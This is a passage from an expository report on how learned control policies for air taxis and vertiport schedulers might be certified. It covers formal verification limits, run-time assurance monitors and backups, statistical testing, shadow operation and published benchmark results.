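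Checking aircraft in pairs does not solve this, because a turn that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another. Bak and Tran's intruder also flew straight, whereas every aircraft at the two-pad vertiport runs a copy of the policy and reacts to the others. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's format for stating properties, can now describe several copies of one network, so such questions can at least be stated. However, each copy adds its own units to split, and Katz and colleagues succeeded only with small networks when they tried two copies side by side to test robustness.

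Proof can currently support a separation policy that considers one intruder at a time, with few inputs and a limited range of speeds. For a policy that manages a whole crowded corridor at once, a developer could prove specific properties, such as a limit on the turn rate it commands, but not that it keeps the aircraft apart.

### Properties nobody wrote down

A verifier checks only the properties engineers specify, and those properties can be wrong. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found that 35 networks violated this property, but Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The mistake was in the property and was harmless, but a property that is too weak would let a dangerous network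 pass.

Missing properties are harder to notice. NASA researchers have tried to find them with Prophecy, a tool described in *AI/ML Assurance* (Brat, Ellis and Brandt) that infers rules from a trained network. Each rule has the form "if certain units show a particular pattern, the output has a particular property". An engineer who reads that the policy always turns left under some pattern might realise that it shouldn't. But the engineer still has to work out which traffic situations produce the pattern, and a network may have too many rules for anyone to read.

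One property that specifies the outcome can replace many that specify commands. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties described an intruder catching up from behind while the aircraft moves out of its way. Bak and Tran still found that failure because they checked whether any near collision was possible.

Even so, a proof that a policy avoids one kind of harm does not rule out others. In the Boeing network, Liu and colleagues found a point where a small change in the inputs switched the command from a strong left turn to a right turn. With noisy sensors, an aircraft following such commands could swing from side to side, frightening or injuring its passengers, even if it were proven never to come within 500 feet of another aircraft.

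## The case for an independent monitor that can take over

Engineers can prove very little about a large neural network, but they may not need to if a simpler program can always take control from it. In this approach, called run-time assurance, the learned policy flies the aircraft almost all the time while a certified monitor watches, and a certified backup takes over when danger is near. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) assumes that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

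A manufacturer could then use a network of any size or type, including the graph and attention networks that most verification tools can't handle, and could retrain it without repeating the whole certification. The costly certification evidence would cover a few small conventional programs instead.

### The parts of the architecture

The idea predates today's neural networks. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, researchers proposed it for control systems in 1998 under the name Simplex, and one of them, Lui Sha, later described it as using simplicity to control complexity. Airliners already use something similar. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

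ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the idea into requirements. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems, which could include an arrival scheduler.

| Part | Job | In the separation example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted function | Controls the aircraft nearly all the time | The learned separation policy |
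| Input manager | Discards invalid data and checks that the rest is consistent | Compares each position report with the aircraft's last known speed and heading |
| Monitor | Detects that the aircraft is about to leave the safe region | Compares the gap and closing speed with a threshold |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects either the policy or the backup to the flight controls |
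| Backup | Keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps less efficiently | Slows down until the gap stops closing |

The backup can be much cruder than the learned policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A learned separation policy may have to fit six aircraft into a narrow corridor with little delay, while its backup only has to stop the gap between two of them from closing.

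Some designs use a filter instead of a Simplex switch. The filter changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe, so control passes gradually, whereas the switch replaces the command outright. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) covers both.

### When to hand over

A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the aircraft safe from that state onward. All such states form the recoverable set. The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the aircraft is still in that set, which is usually well before anything looks wrong.

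Suppose one aircraft follows another that holds a steady speed. The gap between them is *d* metres, the required minimum is *m*, and the gap is closing at *v* metres a second. The backup can cut the closing speed by *b* metres a second every second. It therefore needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop the gap from closing, and the gap shrinks by *v*²/2*b* metres in that time. The state is recoverable if

*d* ≥ *m* + *v*²/2*b*.

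The backup cannot act at once, however. Position reports are slightly old, the monitor checks only at intervals, and the aircraft takes time to respond. Call the longest total delay τ. During the delay the learned policy is still in control and may make matters worse, raising the closing speed by up to *a* metres a second every second. To be safe, the monitor must hand over as soon as

*d* ≤ *m* + *v*τ + ½*a*τ² + (*v* + *a*τ)²/2*b*.

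If the minimum gap is 250 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres a second, and *a* and *b* both equal 1, a monitor with no delay could wait until the gap had shrunk to 300 metres. With a three-second delay, it must act at 369 metres. ASTM allows a person to serve as the backup, but a pilot who takes eight seconds to notice the warning and respond would need the warning at 524 metres.

ASTM requires designers to account for this whole sequence, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The practice also distinguishes the threshold, at which the backup starts, from the outer bound, here 250 metres. Crossing the threshold is routine, but crossing the bound means that the run-time assurance system has failed.

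With a cautious threshold, the monitor will often interrupt a policy that was about to slow down anyway. ASTM therefore advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. If the monitor returned control at 370 metres, the policy might close the gap again within seconds, so a designer might have the monitor wait until the gap reached 450 metres.

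Few real situations have a recoverable set as simple as this one. With turns, wind and several aircraft, engineers have to approximate the set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the existing methods into formulas worked out in advance, stored approximations of the set, and proofs computed on demand in flight. All of them trade computing time against caution. An approximation that is too small triggers needless handovers, and one that is too large triggers some handovers too late.

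*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't require calculating the set. Before a learned command takes effect, the software computes the path the backup would follow from the resulting state and checks it for collisions. If the path is safe, the software stores it and allows the command. Otherwise the aircraft follows the last stored path. Because a checked path is always available, even the backup can be a neural network. The paper includes a proof that the method is safe, which holds only if the other aircraft move as the check predicted. In simulation, the method prevented collisions among groups of F-16 fighters whose networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

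### Dividing the assurance levels

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write F3269, explain that the monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level required of the function they constrain. If a separation error could be catastrophic, all three must meet level A on EASA's scale. That is demanding but feasible, since the monitor in the example evaluates one inequality, which engineers can trace and test under DO-178C.

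The learned policy can then have a lower assurance level. If the other parts work, its worst failure causes an unnecessary or abrupt handover, which startles the passengers and gives the pilot more to do. A safety assessment might grade that effect as minor, which would put the policy at level D.

The policy still has to be good. Suppose it starts to leave the safe region once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to rescue the aircraft once in a million attempts. The whole system then fails roughly once in a billion hours, which meets the European target. If the policy needs rescuing every hour, the monitor and backup can fail no more than once in a billion attempts to meet the same target, and nobody could show that by testing. ASTM accordingly advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

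The calculation also assumes that the failures are unrelated, which is doubtful because the policy is most likely to err in strong gusts or with bad position data, and those conditions make it harder for the backup to recover.

### Fighters that pull themselves up

The best flight record for this architecture comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against human error and entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. ASTM includes ground collision avoidance as a worked example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the untrusted function. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment before a crash becomes unavoidable, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

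According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft and is installed on more than 600 F-16s. Air Force Magazine reported that in one of the first saves, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep gun attack a split second before impact. In another save, it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on those two types of aircraft.

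Civil aircraft are a harder case. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a NASA version for light aircraft, which prevented 98.5 per cent of the crashes in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. When run on recordings of more than 8,000 ordinary flights, however, it would have taken control unnecessarily in over 30 per cent of them. Most of these false activations happened near airports, where aircraft fly towards the ground as part of a normal landing. One came during a touch-and-go landing, and another while a pilot was practising for an emergency. Air taxis would probably have this problem more often than F-16s, which spend little of their time landing, because an air taxi on a ten-minute trip is never far from a vertiport.

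The developers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first among their goals, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, apply the same goals to light aircraft in a report that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy. They tested a system on 53 flights. Citing the Boeing 737 Max, they argue that a safety system's developers must also limit the collisions it might cause. They propose limiting false activations that create a risk of collision to one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 en route. They would accept one failure to clear the terrain per 1,000 hours, and would allow the software to be level C.

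Those figures are far looser than the targets for air taxis, and LeClair and colleagues have a good reason for them. A ground-collision system acts when the pilot is already about to crash, so one that fails occasionally still saves lives. The monitor in an air taxi would instead be the regulator's reason for allowing an untrusted policy to fly passengers, so its failures would cause deaths that a conventional aircraft might have avoided.

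Learned policies have also flown the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force converted into a research aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made 21 flights to test agents trained by machine learning, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off at any time but did not need to during the dogfights. The flights were an advance in testing learned control at high speed, but the backup was a trained test pilot in reserved airspace, which a commercial air taxi could hardly provide.

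### A shield added after the crashes

A recent experiment shows how much a monitor can improve a weak policy. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a network to fly a small simulated quadrotor through forests using a forward-facing camera. The first version imitated an expert program almost perfectly on recorded flights but failed all 60 of its missions, because it had learned to repeat its own last command. The expert then corrected the network in situations that arose from the network's own flying, and this further training raised the success rate to about one in five.

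Lee then added a shield, a conventional program with no learned parts. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds after the camera detects them and removes the part of any command that would bring the vehicle too close to one. If the vehicle gets too close anyway, the shield backs it away along the path it has already flown. Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield.

| Outcome | Policy alone | Policy with shield |
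|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

Five other versions of the policy improved by similar amounts, but more than one mission in five still ended in a crash. Lee does not claim that the shield guarantees safety, partly because it cannot avoid obstacles that the camera has never seen. In a trial of an early version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the vehicle, mostly into trees beside or behind the camera.

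Delay caused a separate problem for an earlier safety layer, which limited the vehicle's speed so that it could always stop within the free space ahead. The reasoning was much the same as for the switching condition above. Lee proved that the rule works if braking starts within the allowed reaction time, at most 0.53 seconds. The simulated vehicle did nothing for 0.24 seconds after a command and then took roughly another half second to make most of the change, so the proof, though correct, did not apply to it.

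The shield also turned many crashes into timeouts, in which the quadrotor survived without finishing its mission. That is a good outcome for a small drone in a forest, but an air taxi uses up its battery while it is delayed.

### Why an air taxi is harder

An air taxi is not safe until it has landed, so a backup that only avoids the next collision is not enough. A driverless car can usually stop, and an F-16 that has pulled up has open sky ahead of it, but an air taxi can hover only briefly and uses charge while it does. Its recoverable set must therefore contain only states from which it can reach a pad and has enough energy to wait until that pad is free.

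Because each aircraft needs a pad, its safety also depends on the other aircraft. Suppose two aircraft can each divert to the same neighbouring vertiport, which has one free place. Each aircraft's monitor finds a reachable pad and reports that the state is recoverable. If their destination closes, only one can use that place. Separate monitors cannot detect this conflict, however well each one is certified. The operator could reserve a place for each aircraft before departure, but then the second aircraft would have to stay on the ground.

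Several aircraft may also switch to their backups together. They run the same software, so a line of gusts or a fault in the position data could trigger all their monitors within seconds. The switching condition assumed that the aircraft ahead holds its speed. If its own backup slows it by 15 metres a second, and the aircraft behind begins the same manoeuvre three seconds later, the gap shrinks by a further 15 × 3 = 45 metres. Engineers can add that margin to the threshold, but doing so causes more false alarms. Manoeuvres that are safe for one aircraft but dangerous when many perform them at once are harder to handle. For example, climbing 100 metres takes an aircraft clear of the traffic below only if that traffic does not climb too.

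### A backup for the arrival scheduler

The simplest backup for the scheduler at the two-pad vertiport lands aircraft in the order they joined the queue, with a fixed gap between landings. That gap must be long enough for bad conditions. If the actual gaps vary around the planned gap with a standard deviation of 12 seconds, a planned gap of 120 seconds leaves 0.6 per cent of them below the 90-second minimum.

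The longer gap cuts the capacity of the two pads from 80 aircraft an hour to 60. This would not matter in an average hour, because the stands limit the vertiport to 18 landings. But if a pad closed with six aircraft waiting, the last would land ten minutes after the first, compared with seven and a half minutes at the minimum gap.

A backup that lands aircraft first come, first served can also land them in a bad order. Suppose one pad is open and four aircraft arrive in turn with 35, 33, 31 and 25 per cent charge. The handover takes one minute, and each aircraft uses one percentage point a minute while it waits. The fourth aircraft lands after seven minutes with 18 per cent, below the operator's 20 per cent minimum. If the backup lands the aircraft with the lowest charge first, all four stay above 20 per cent.

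Landing the aircraft from lowest charge to highest is the best way to keep them all above the limit. If another order keeps them all above it but lands one aircraft just before another with less charge, the two can safely swap places. The one with less charge then lands earlier, and the other has enough charge to wait for the later slot. Repeating such swaps eventually sorts the whole queue, so if any order works, lowest to highest does too.

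The sorted order therefore gives the backup's recoverable set. With *c*ₖ again the charge of the aircraft in place *k*, the charge condition from the scheduler's design domain becomes

*c*ₖ ≥ 21 + 2(*k* − 1)

once it includes the handover and the longer gaps. A monitor can apply this condition to the situation that a learned plan would lead to, and reject the plan if the backup could no longer cope. The small checker for conventional scheduling could not do that.

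The condition restricts the learned scheduler even on days when the backup never runs. If every aircraft arrives with 30 per cent charge, seven could land safely with gaps of 90 seconds and no handover, but the condition limits the queue to five, even while both pads are open. This could remove much of the extra efficiency that justified using a learned scheduler.

An operator might still prefer first come, first served, because pilots know their place in the queue and the order doesn't depend on charge reports, which can be wrong. But the operator would have to admit fewer aircraft or require more charge from those at the back of the queue.

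### The true state and a safe backup

Critics reject two assumptions behind run-time assurance. The first is that the monitor has accurate data on the aircraft's state. In the separation example, the monitor hands over control when the gap falls to 369 metres. If faulty position data make the gap look 100 metres longer than it is, the handover comes at a true gap of 269 metres, and in the worst case the aircraft end up 150 metres apart, below the 250-metre minimum. The input manager would probably catch a sudden jump in position but might miss a steady error, which can look consistent.

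A second copy of the monitor would not help, because both copies would read the same wrong data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, because identical copies can fail in the same way. It also extends the Simplex idea to perception software. Filters can reduce position errors when satellite navigation degrades, but only within limits. The scheduler's monitor has a similar weakness because it relies on an estimated state of charge.

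The other assumption is that a safe backup always exists. F3269 requires designers to identify where both the monitor and the backup work, and to use the system only there. Nagarajan and colleagues advise them to fill any gaps with new monitors or backups, or to prohibit operation there. A designer can prohibit a flight before it leaves. But if both pads close while an aircraft is on its way, and the neighbouring vertiport has just assigned its last free place to another aircraft, the flight is already in one of those gaps because the backup has nowhere to take it.

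## The case for statistical testing and experience in service

Supporters of statistical evidence would judge a learned policy by its measured safety. If it has handled enough representative flights with few enough failures, they see no need for a traced requirement or a proof as well. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) made this case for Xwing, a San Francisco company working on autonomous flight, in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. They treat each network as a "black box" because network designs are too numerous and change too quickly to certify individually. They argue that knowing more about a network's inner layers may help a developer fix it, but that certification should depend on how the whole system performs, as it does for hardware.

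Counting accidents also credits a policy with those it prevents. Suppose air taxi pilots without help would collide ten times in 100 million flight hours. A learned separation policy prevents nine of those collisions but causes a new one, so the total falls to two. The policy's failure rate is still ten times a target of one failure in a billion hours. A regulator who looked only at its failures would reject it, leaving passengers with five times as many collisions.

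### Three billion hours without a failure

The main difficulty is the number of hours. If a policy fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the probability that it gets through *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). After a perfect record, a regulator can rule out any rate so high that a record this good would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

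e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *T* ≈ 3/*T*.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need 1,500 years to accumulate them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or nearly 2,400 years. At the looser target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet would need 150 years with no failures.

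Weaker claims need far fewer flight hours. With 1.5 million hours free of fatal accidents, the same fleet could show that its rate is below two fatal accidents per million hours, the better end of ANAC's range for small aircraft flying for hire. That would take nine months. But if those are passenger flights, the passengers bear the risk before anyone knows how large it is. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA would rather gather early experience with AI on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

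Statistical testing also combines well with a monitor. If the policy is allowed to need rescuing once in 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours without a rescue would support that figure. If the monitor and backup are allowed to fail once in a million attempts, they would need three million successful rescues, but testers can stage these in a simulator without waiting for the policy to go wrong.

### Two arguments from 1993

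In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that nobody could measure software failure rates this low. One pair, Butler and Finelli, considered a system that fails once in ten billion hours in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also tested a popular shortcut. The failure rate falls as developers fix bugs, so a curve fitted to the early improvement might predict the rate after the last fix. They fitted such curves to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 98 per cent after the first bug was fixed to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The curve predicted that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them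 would take 340,000 years of testing. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time is only 16 months. The exception doesn't apply to a flight-control system, which gets at least ten inputs a second. The arrival scheduler makes one plan every ten seconds, so its input rate falls between those two cases.

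Cheap computing has since weakened this part of their argument. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors can simulate three billion hours in 300 hours, which is less than two weeks. However, the simulator contains only the hazards that someone put into it. If an unmodelled fault in position data makes the policy fail once in ten million flight hours, the true failure rate is 100 times the target, and the simulator will not reveal this however long it runs.

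Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour was reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They objected that testing yields less and less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Tests tend to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

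Neither paper shows that measurement is useless at lower levels of reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a developer who does only what a standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing even for the most critical functions, while another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

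### What earlier evidence can add

A regulator usually knows something about a system before testing it. If it knew nothing and considered every failure rate equally likely, a system that had run for *T* hours without failing would have only an even chance of running for another *T* hours without a failure. Reviews of the training data, proofs of particular properties and the record of similar systems can all justify a better starting assumption, which Bayes' rule combines with the test results.

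Suppose reviewers are 90 per cent sure that a policy practically never fails, and assign the other 10 per cent to a hidden fault that causes a failure once in a million hours. After three million hours without a failure, which the fleet would fly in 18 months, the probability of the fault drops to about half of one per cent. But if the hidden fault causes a failure only once in 100 million hours, the same record lowers its probability from 10 per cent to just 9.7. The regulator therefore still depends on the reviewers to judge how likely the rarer fault is.

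The reviewers' uncertainty limits what they can contribute. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that experts can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. An expert might be 99.9 per cent sure that the chance of failure on any landing is below one in a billion, but have no opinion about how likely failure is if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, the policy would then fail on every landing, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as about one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability one can establish, but not by enough.

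### Fewer simulated hours

Most simulated hours are uneventful, so testers can use importance sampling to draw dangerous cases more often and then correct for the over-sampling. If a case *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*) in service and the tester draws it with probability *q*(*x*), the tester weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated chance of failure is the sum of those weights divided by the number of cases drawn.

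At the two-pad vertiport, a pad closure, strong gusts and an aircraft low on charge coincide about five times in a million hours, if they are independent. If the scheduler fails in one in 100 of these coincidences, it fails this way once in 20 million hours, and ordinary simulation would take two billion simulated hours to show 100 failures. With importance sampling, the tester can run 10,000 cases that all contain the coincidence, see about 100 failures, and multiply the 1 per cent failure rate by the five coincidences per million hours to get the same hourly rate.

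The saving depends on knowing *p*. If strong gusts also blow debris onto the pads and make a closure ten times as likely, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The tester must also sample every kind of case that can cause a failure, because the calculation leaves out failures in any kind that wasn't sampled.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers have used on the FAA's ACAS X, finds dangerous cases automatically. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulated encounter, such as gusts, sensor noise and the other pilot's manoeuvres, and earns a reward for bringing the aircraft dangerously close. It loses points for unlikely disturbances, usually in proportion to the logarithm of their probability, so it searches for the most plausible way to cause a failure. For example, if gusts follow a bell curve, five successive gusts of one standard deviation are about 245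 times as likely as one gust of four standard deviations and four calm intervals. If both sequences cause a collision, the program should report the five mild gusts.

Such a search can find failures that random simulation almost never reaches, like those Bak and Tran found by working backwards from near collisions. But adaptive stress testing produces examples of failure, not a failure rate, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the scenarios that lead to failure. The method also exploits errors in the simulator. If simulated intruders can turn faster than real aircraft, many of the failures it finds will be impossible in flight. Durand and colleagues add that the method works only for systems that make a series of decisions. These include schedulers and separation policies, but not programs that interpret single images.

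### Xwing's test of vision-based landing

Xwing wanted to certify a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. In Durand and colleagues' illustrative safety assessment, failing to detect the runway is a major failure condition, which is allowed at most once in 10,000 approaches. Showing by random testing that the network meets this limit would take 30,000 approaches without a miss.

Their alternative is a statistical verifier, which Moss and other researchers had developed earlier. It describes each landing approach by a few numbers, which might include the distance to the runway, the visibility and the angle of the sun. After testing a handful of simulated approaches, it fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail. It uses the surrogate to choose which approaches to test next, and repeats this until it can estimate the failure probability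 over the whole domain with importance sampling. A separate team keeps the final test data, which the developers never see. Flight tests have to confirm that the simulator's images are realistic.

The surrogate reduces the number of tests needed by assuming that similar conditions lead to similar results. If the detector fails whenever fog is thicker than some value, ten tests that each halve the remaining range will find that value to within a thousandth of the original range. But a failure at one sun angle, with successes on either side, could go unnoticed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that such continuity assumptions "cannot be used in validating software", because specific, non-obvious combinations of events cause software to fail. Boeing's collision-avoidance network switches abruptly from a left turn to a right, which supports their warning.

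This weakness matters less in Xwing's application than in most, because the detector does not steer the aircraft, conventional systems check its output, and the target is 100,000 times looser than one in a billion. The same method would be much less convincing for a separation policy that no other system checks.

### Running in the shadow of the real system

Real traffic can supply evidence without putting anyone at risk if the policy has no authority. In shadow operation, the policy receives live data and the developer records what it would have done, while people or conventional software make the decisions. The air traffic agent trained in BluebirdDT had a trial of this kind. According to mefby, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 allows such experience to be used as evidence.

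Shadow operation is good at exposing wrong assumptions about ordinary conditions. The scheduler's simulator might use a standard deviation of 8 seconds for the gaps between landings when the real figure is 12. Thirty landings would usually be enough to tell the difference, and the two-pad vertiport handles that many in under two hours. Estimating the rate of rare failures takes far longer. A vertiport that is open ten hours a day operates for 3,650 hours a year, so a year without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,200 hours.

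Shadow testing also doesn't show the consequences of a policy's decisions, because they are never carried out. If the scheduler would have landed aircraft 4 first but the supervisor lands aircraft 2, the next plan starts from the situation the supervisor created. A scheduler whose decisions would gradually cause problems in a queue might therefore look sensible at every step. Similarly, nobody can observe whether a turn proposed by a separation policy would have kept the aircraft apart, so the developer has to go back to a simulator to test it.

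### Credit for accidents prevented

Proposed Issue 03 also partly reflects the argument about prevented accidents, since it would allow the assurance level to be reduced by one step for AI that makes operations safer overall. According to mefby, a dedicated EASA board would decide whether to allow the reduction and could not go below a set minimum level.

EASA already does something similar for equipment added to existing light aircraft. *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), a non-binding EASA memorandum, covers single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters and allows, for example, a reduction from level B to level C. The equipment must address a hazard identified in EASA's safety reviews or plans, and must not give the aircraft new capabilities, such as permission to fly on instruments. The reduction does not change the severity or permitted probability of any failure condition. A board judges each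 application because the benefits are hard to measure and the assessment is, in EASA's words, "somewhat subjective".

This works for a device that stabilises a small helicopter, because EASA can compare it with ten years of small-helicopter accidents. Air taxis have no accident record, so a manufacturer claiming that a learned separation policy makes them safer would have to choose another baseline. The result would differ depending on whether that baseline was an unassisted pilot, a helicopter or a car. The credit would also be unavailable for policies whose failure could be catastrophic, which are the hardest to certify. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities in September that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

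Even so, a difference of one level could decide whether a policy is eligible at all. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept learned components only below levels A and B. If that limit stays, a policy whose failure would be hazardous is excluded because it needs level B, but a one-level credit would bring it down to C. EASA would have to decide whether the credit should make such policies eligible. In its 2021 memorandum, EASA warns of a related problem, in which a reduction from C to D also entitles the applicant to an easier way of showing compliance and so counts the same benefit twice.

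### New software and new cities

A service record applies to only one version of a policy. If an operator retrains its policy every three months, its fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 500,000 hours with each version. Even if none of the versions ever fails, the operator cannot demonstrate a failure rate for any version below 3/500,000 per hour, or about one failure in 170,000 hours.

It is unsafe to credit a new version of critical software with the old version's hours in service, as operators will want to do. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining is riskier than correcting one line of code, because it may change every parameter. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that even if the parameters stay the same, a new onboard computer requires an analysis of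 its effects, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. An operator could leave the policy unchanged to preserve its service record, but would then have to keep flying with any fault it discovered.

Moving the same policy to another city causes a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability describes a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. Suppose a fleet has flown three million hours without failure, 5 per cent of them in strong gusts. The overall bound is one failure in a million hours, but only 150,000 of those hours were in gusts, so the bound for gusts is one in 50,000. If the new city has strong gusts 40 per cent of the time, the record supports a rate of no better than one in 125,000 hours, eight times worse. This calculation assumes that gusts are the only difference,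 but the new city might also have hazards missing from the old record, such as tall buildings that reflect satellite signals.

### One policy in every aircraft

The formula 3/*T* also assumes that each flight hour is a separate trial, which is doubtful when every aircraft runs the same network. Suppose 50 aircraft each fly ten hours a day over a city, and a disturbance in position data that makes all 50 policies fail together occurs on average once in ten years. After two years without a failure, the fleet has flown 365,000 hours, and the formula gives a failure rate below 8 per million flight hours with 95 per cent confidence. The true average is 27 per million. The fleet had an 82 per cent chance of avoiding the disturbance over that period, because all the aircraft shared the same two years of exposure to it.

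More aircraft in the same city add flight hours but little evidence about disturbances that affect many aircraft at once. They also make each disturbance worse, because it would send more aircraft off course together, probably more than controllers could handle. An operator could train two policies separately and give each to half the fleet, which would limit the damage if the two failed in different conditions. Butler and Finelli rejected a similar assumption, that separately written programs fail independently, because confirming it at such low failure rates would take more testing than anyone could do.

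## What benchmark results for learned policies show

A statistical case for a learned scheduling or separation policy would start with simulation scores, which researchers have been publishing for several years. The scores come from benchmarks that test several policies on the same simulated traffic. The learned policy usually beats most of the alternatives its developers chose. However, where the results can be converted to rates per flight hour, they often imply a near collision or a loss of separation every few hours. The simulated aircraft also nearly always know one another's exact positions and follow every command immediately.

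### Schedulers scored on delay and profit

*Fast Decision Support for Air Traffic Management at Urban Air Mobility Vertiports* (KrisshnaKumar, Witter and colleagues, 2023) tested an early learned scheduler, a graph-based policy from the University at Buffalo, in Microsoft's drone simulator, AirSim. The simulated vertiport had two ordinary pads, one charging pad and four hovering spots, and served four small multi-rotor vehicles. Over 50 simulated days, the policy averaged 0.3 collisions a day. A plainer neural network with the same training averaged 0.86, and a first-come, first-served rule averaged 2.88.

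The lead over the plainer network could be luck. Collisions varied widely from day to day, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 4.24, so the standard error of the difference is

√((1.7² + 4.24²) ÷ 50) ≈ 0.65,

which is more than the difference itself, 0.56. Luck cannot explain the lead over the first-come rule, but a queue that causes almost three collisions a day is a poor substitute for the spaced queue a real vertiport would use. The plainer network also caused less delay, though it still averaged 7.5 hours per vehicle per day.

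One term in the reward was questionable because it gave the scheduler more points for creating a conflict and then avoiding it than for keeping a vehicle on its pad. When two vehicles were on course to pass within 3 metres of each other, the scheduler gained 5 points for choosing its "avoid collision" action and lost 5 for any other action. It scored zero for a vehicle on the ground.

In *Graph Learning Based Decision Support for Multi-Aircraft Take-Off and Landing*, KrisshnaKumar, Witter and colleagues tested an earlier version of the scheduler with faults that had not occurred in training. The charger had a 5 per cent chance of failing at each step, vehicles had the same chance of failing to take off, and wind sometimes slowed or stopped a vehicle. Average charge fell by 13 per cent and delays grew. There were slightly fewer collisions because fewer vehicles took off, so collision counts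 reported without the number of flights can make a fault look like an improvement in safety.

In *Intelligent vertiport traffic flow management for scalable advanced air mobility operations* (2023), Conrad, Xu and colleagues at Cranfield University scheduled on-demand flights first with mixed-integer programming and then with reinforcement learning. They found that the learned policy was faster and more robust to uncertainty. The speed gain would matter more across a city than at one small vertiport.

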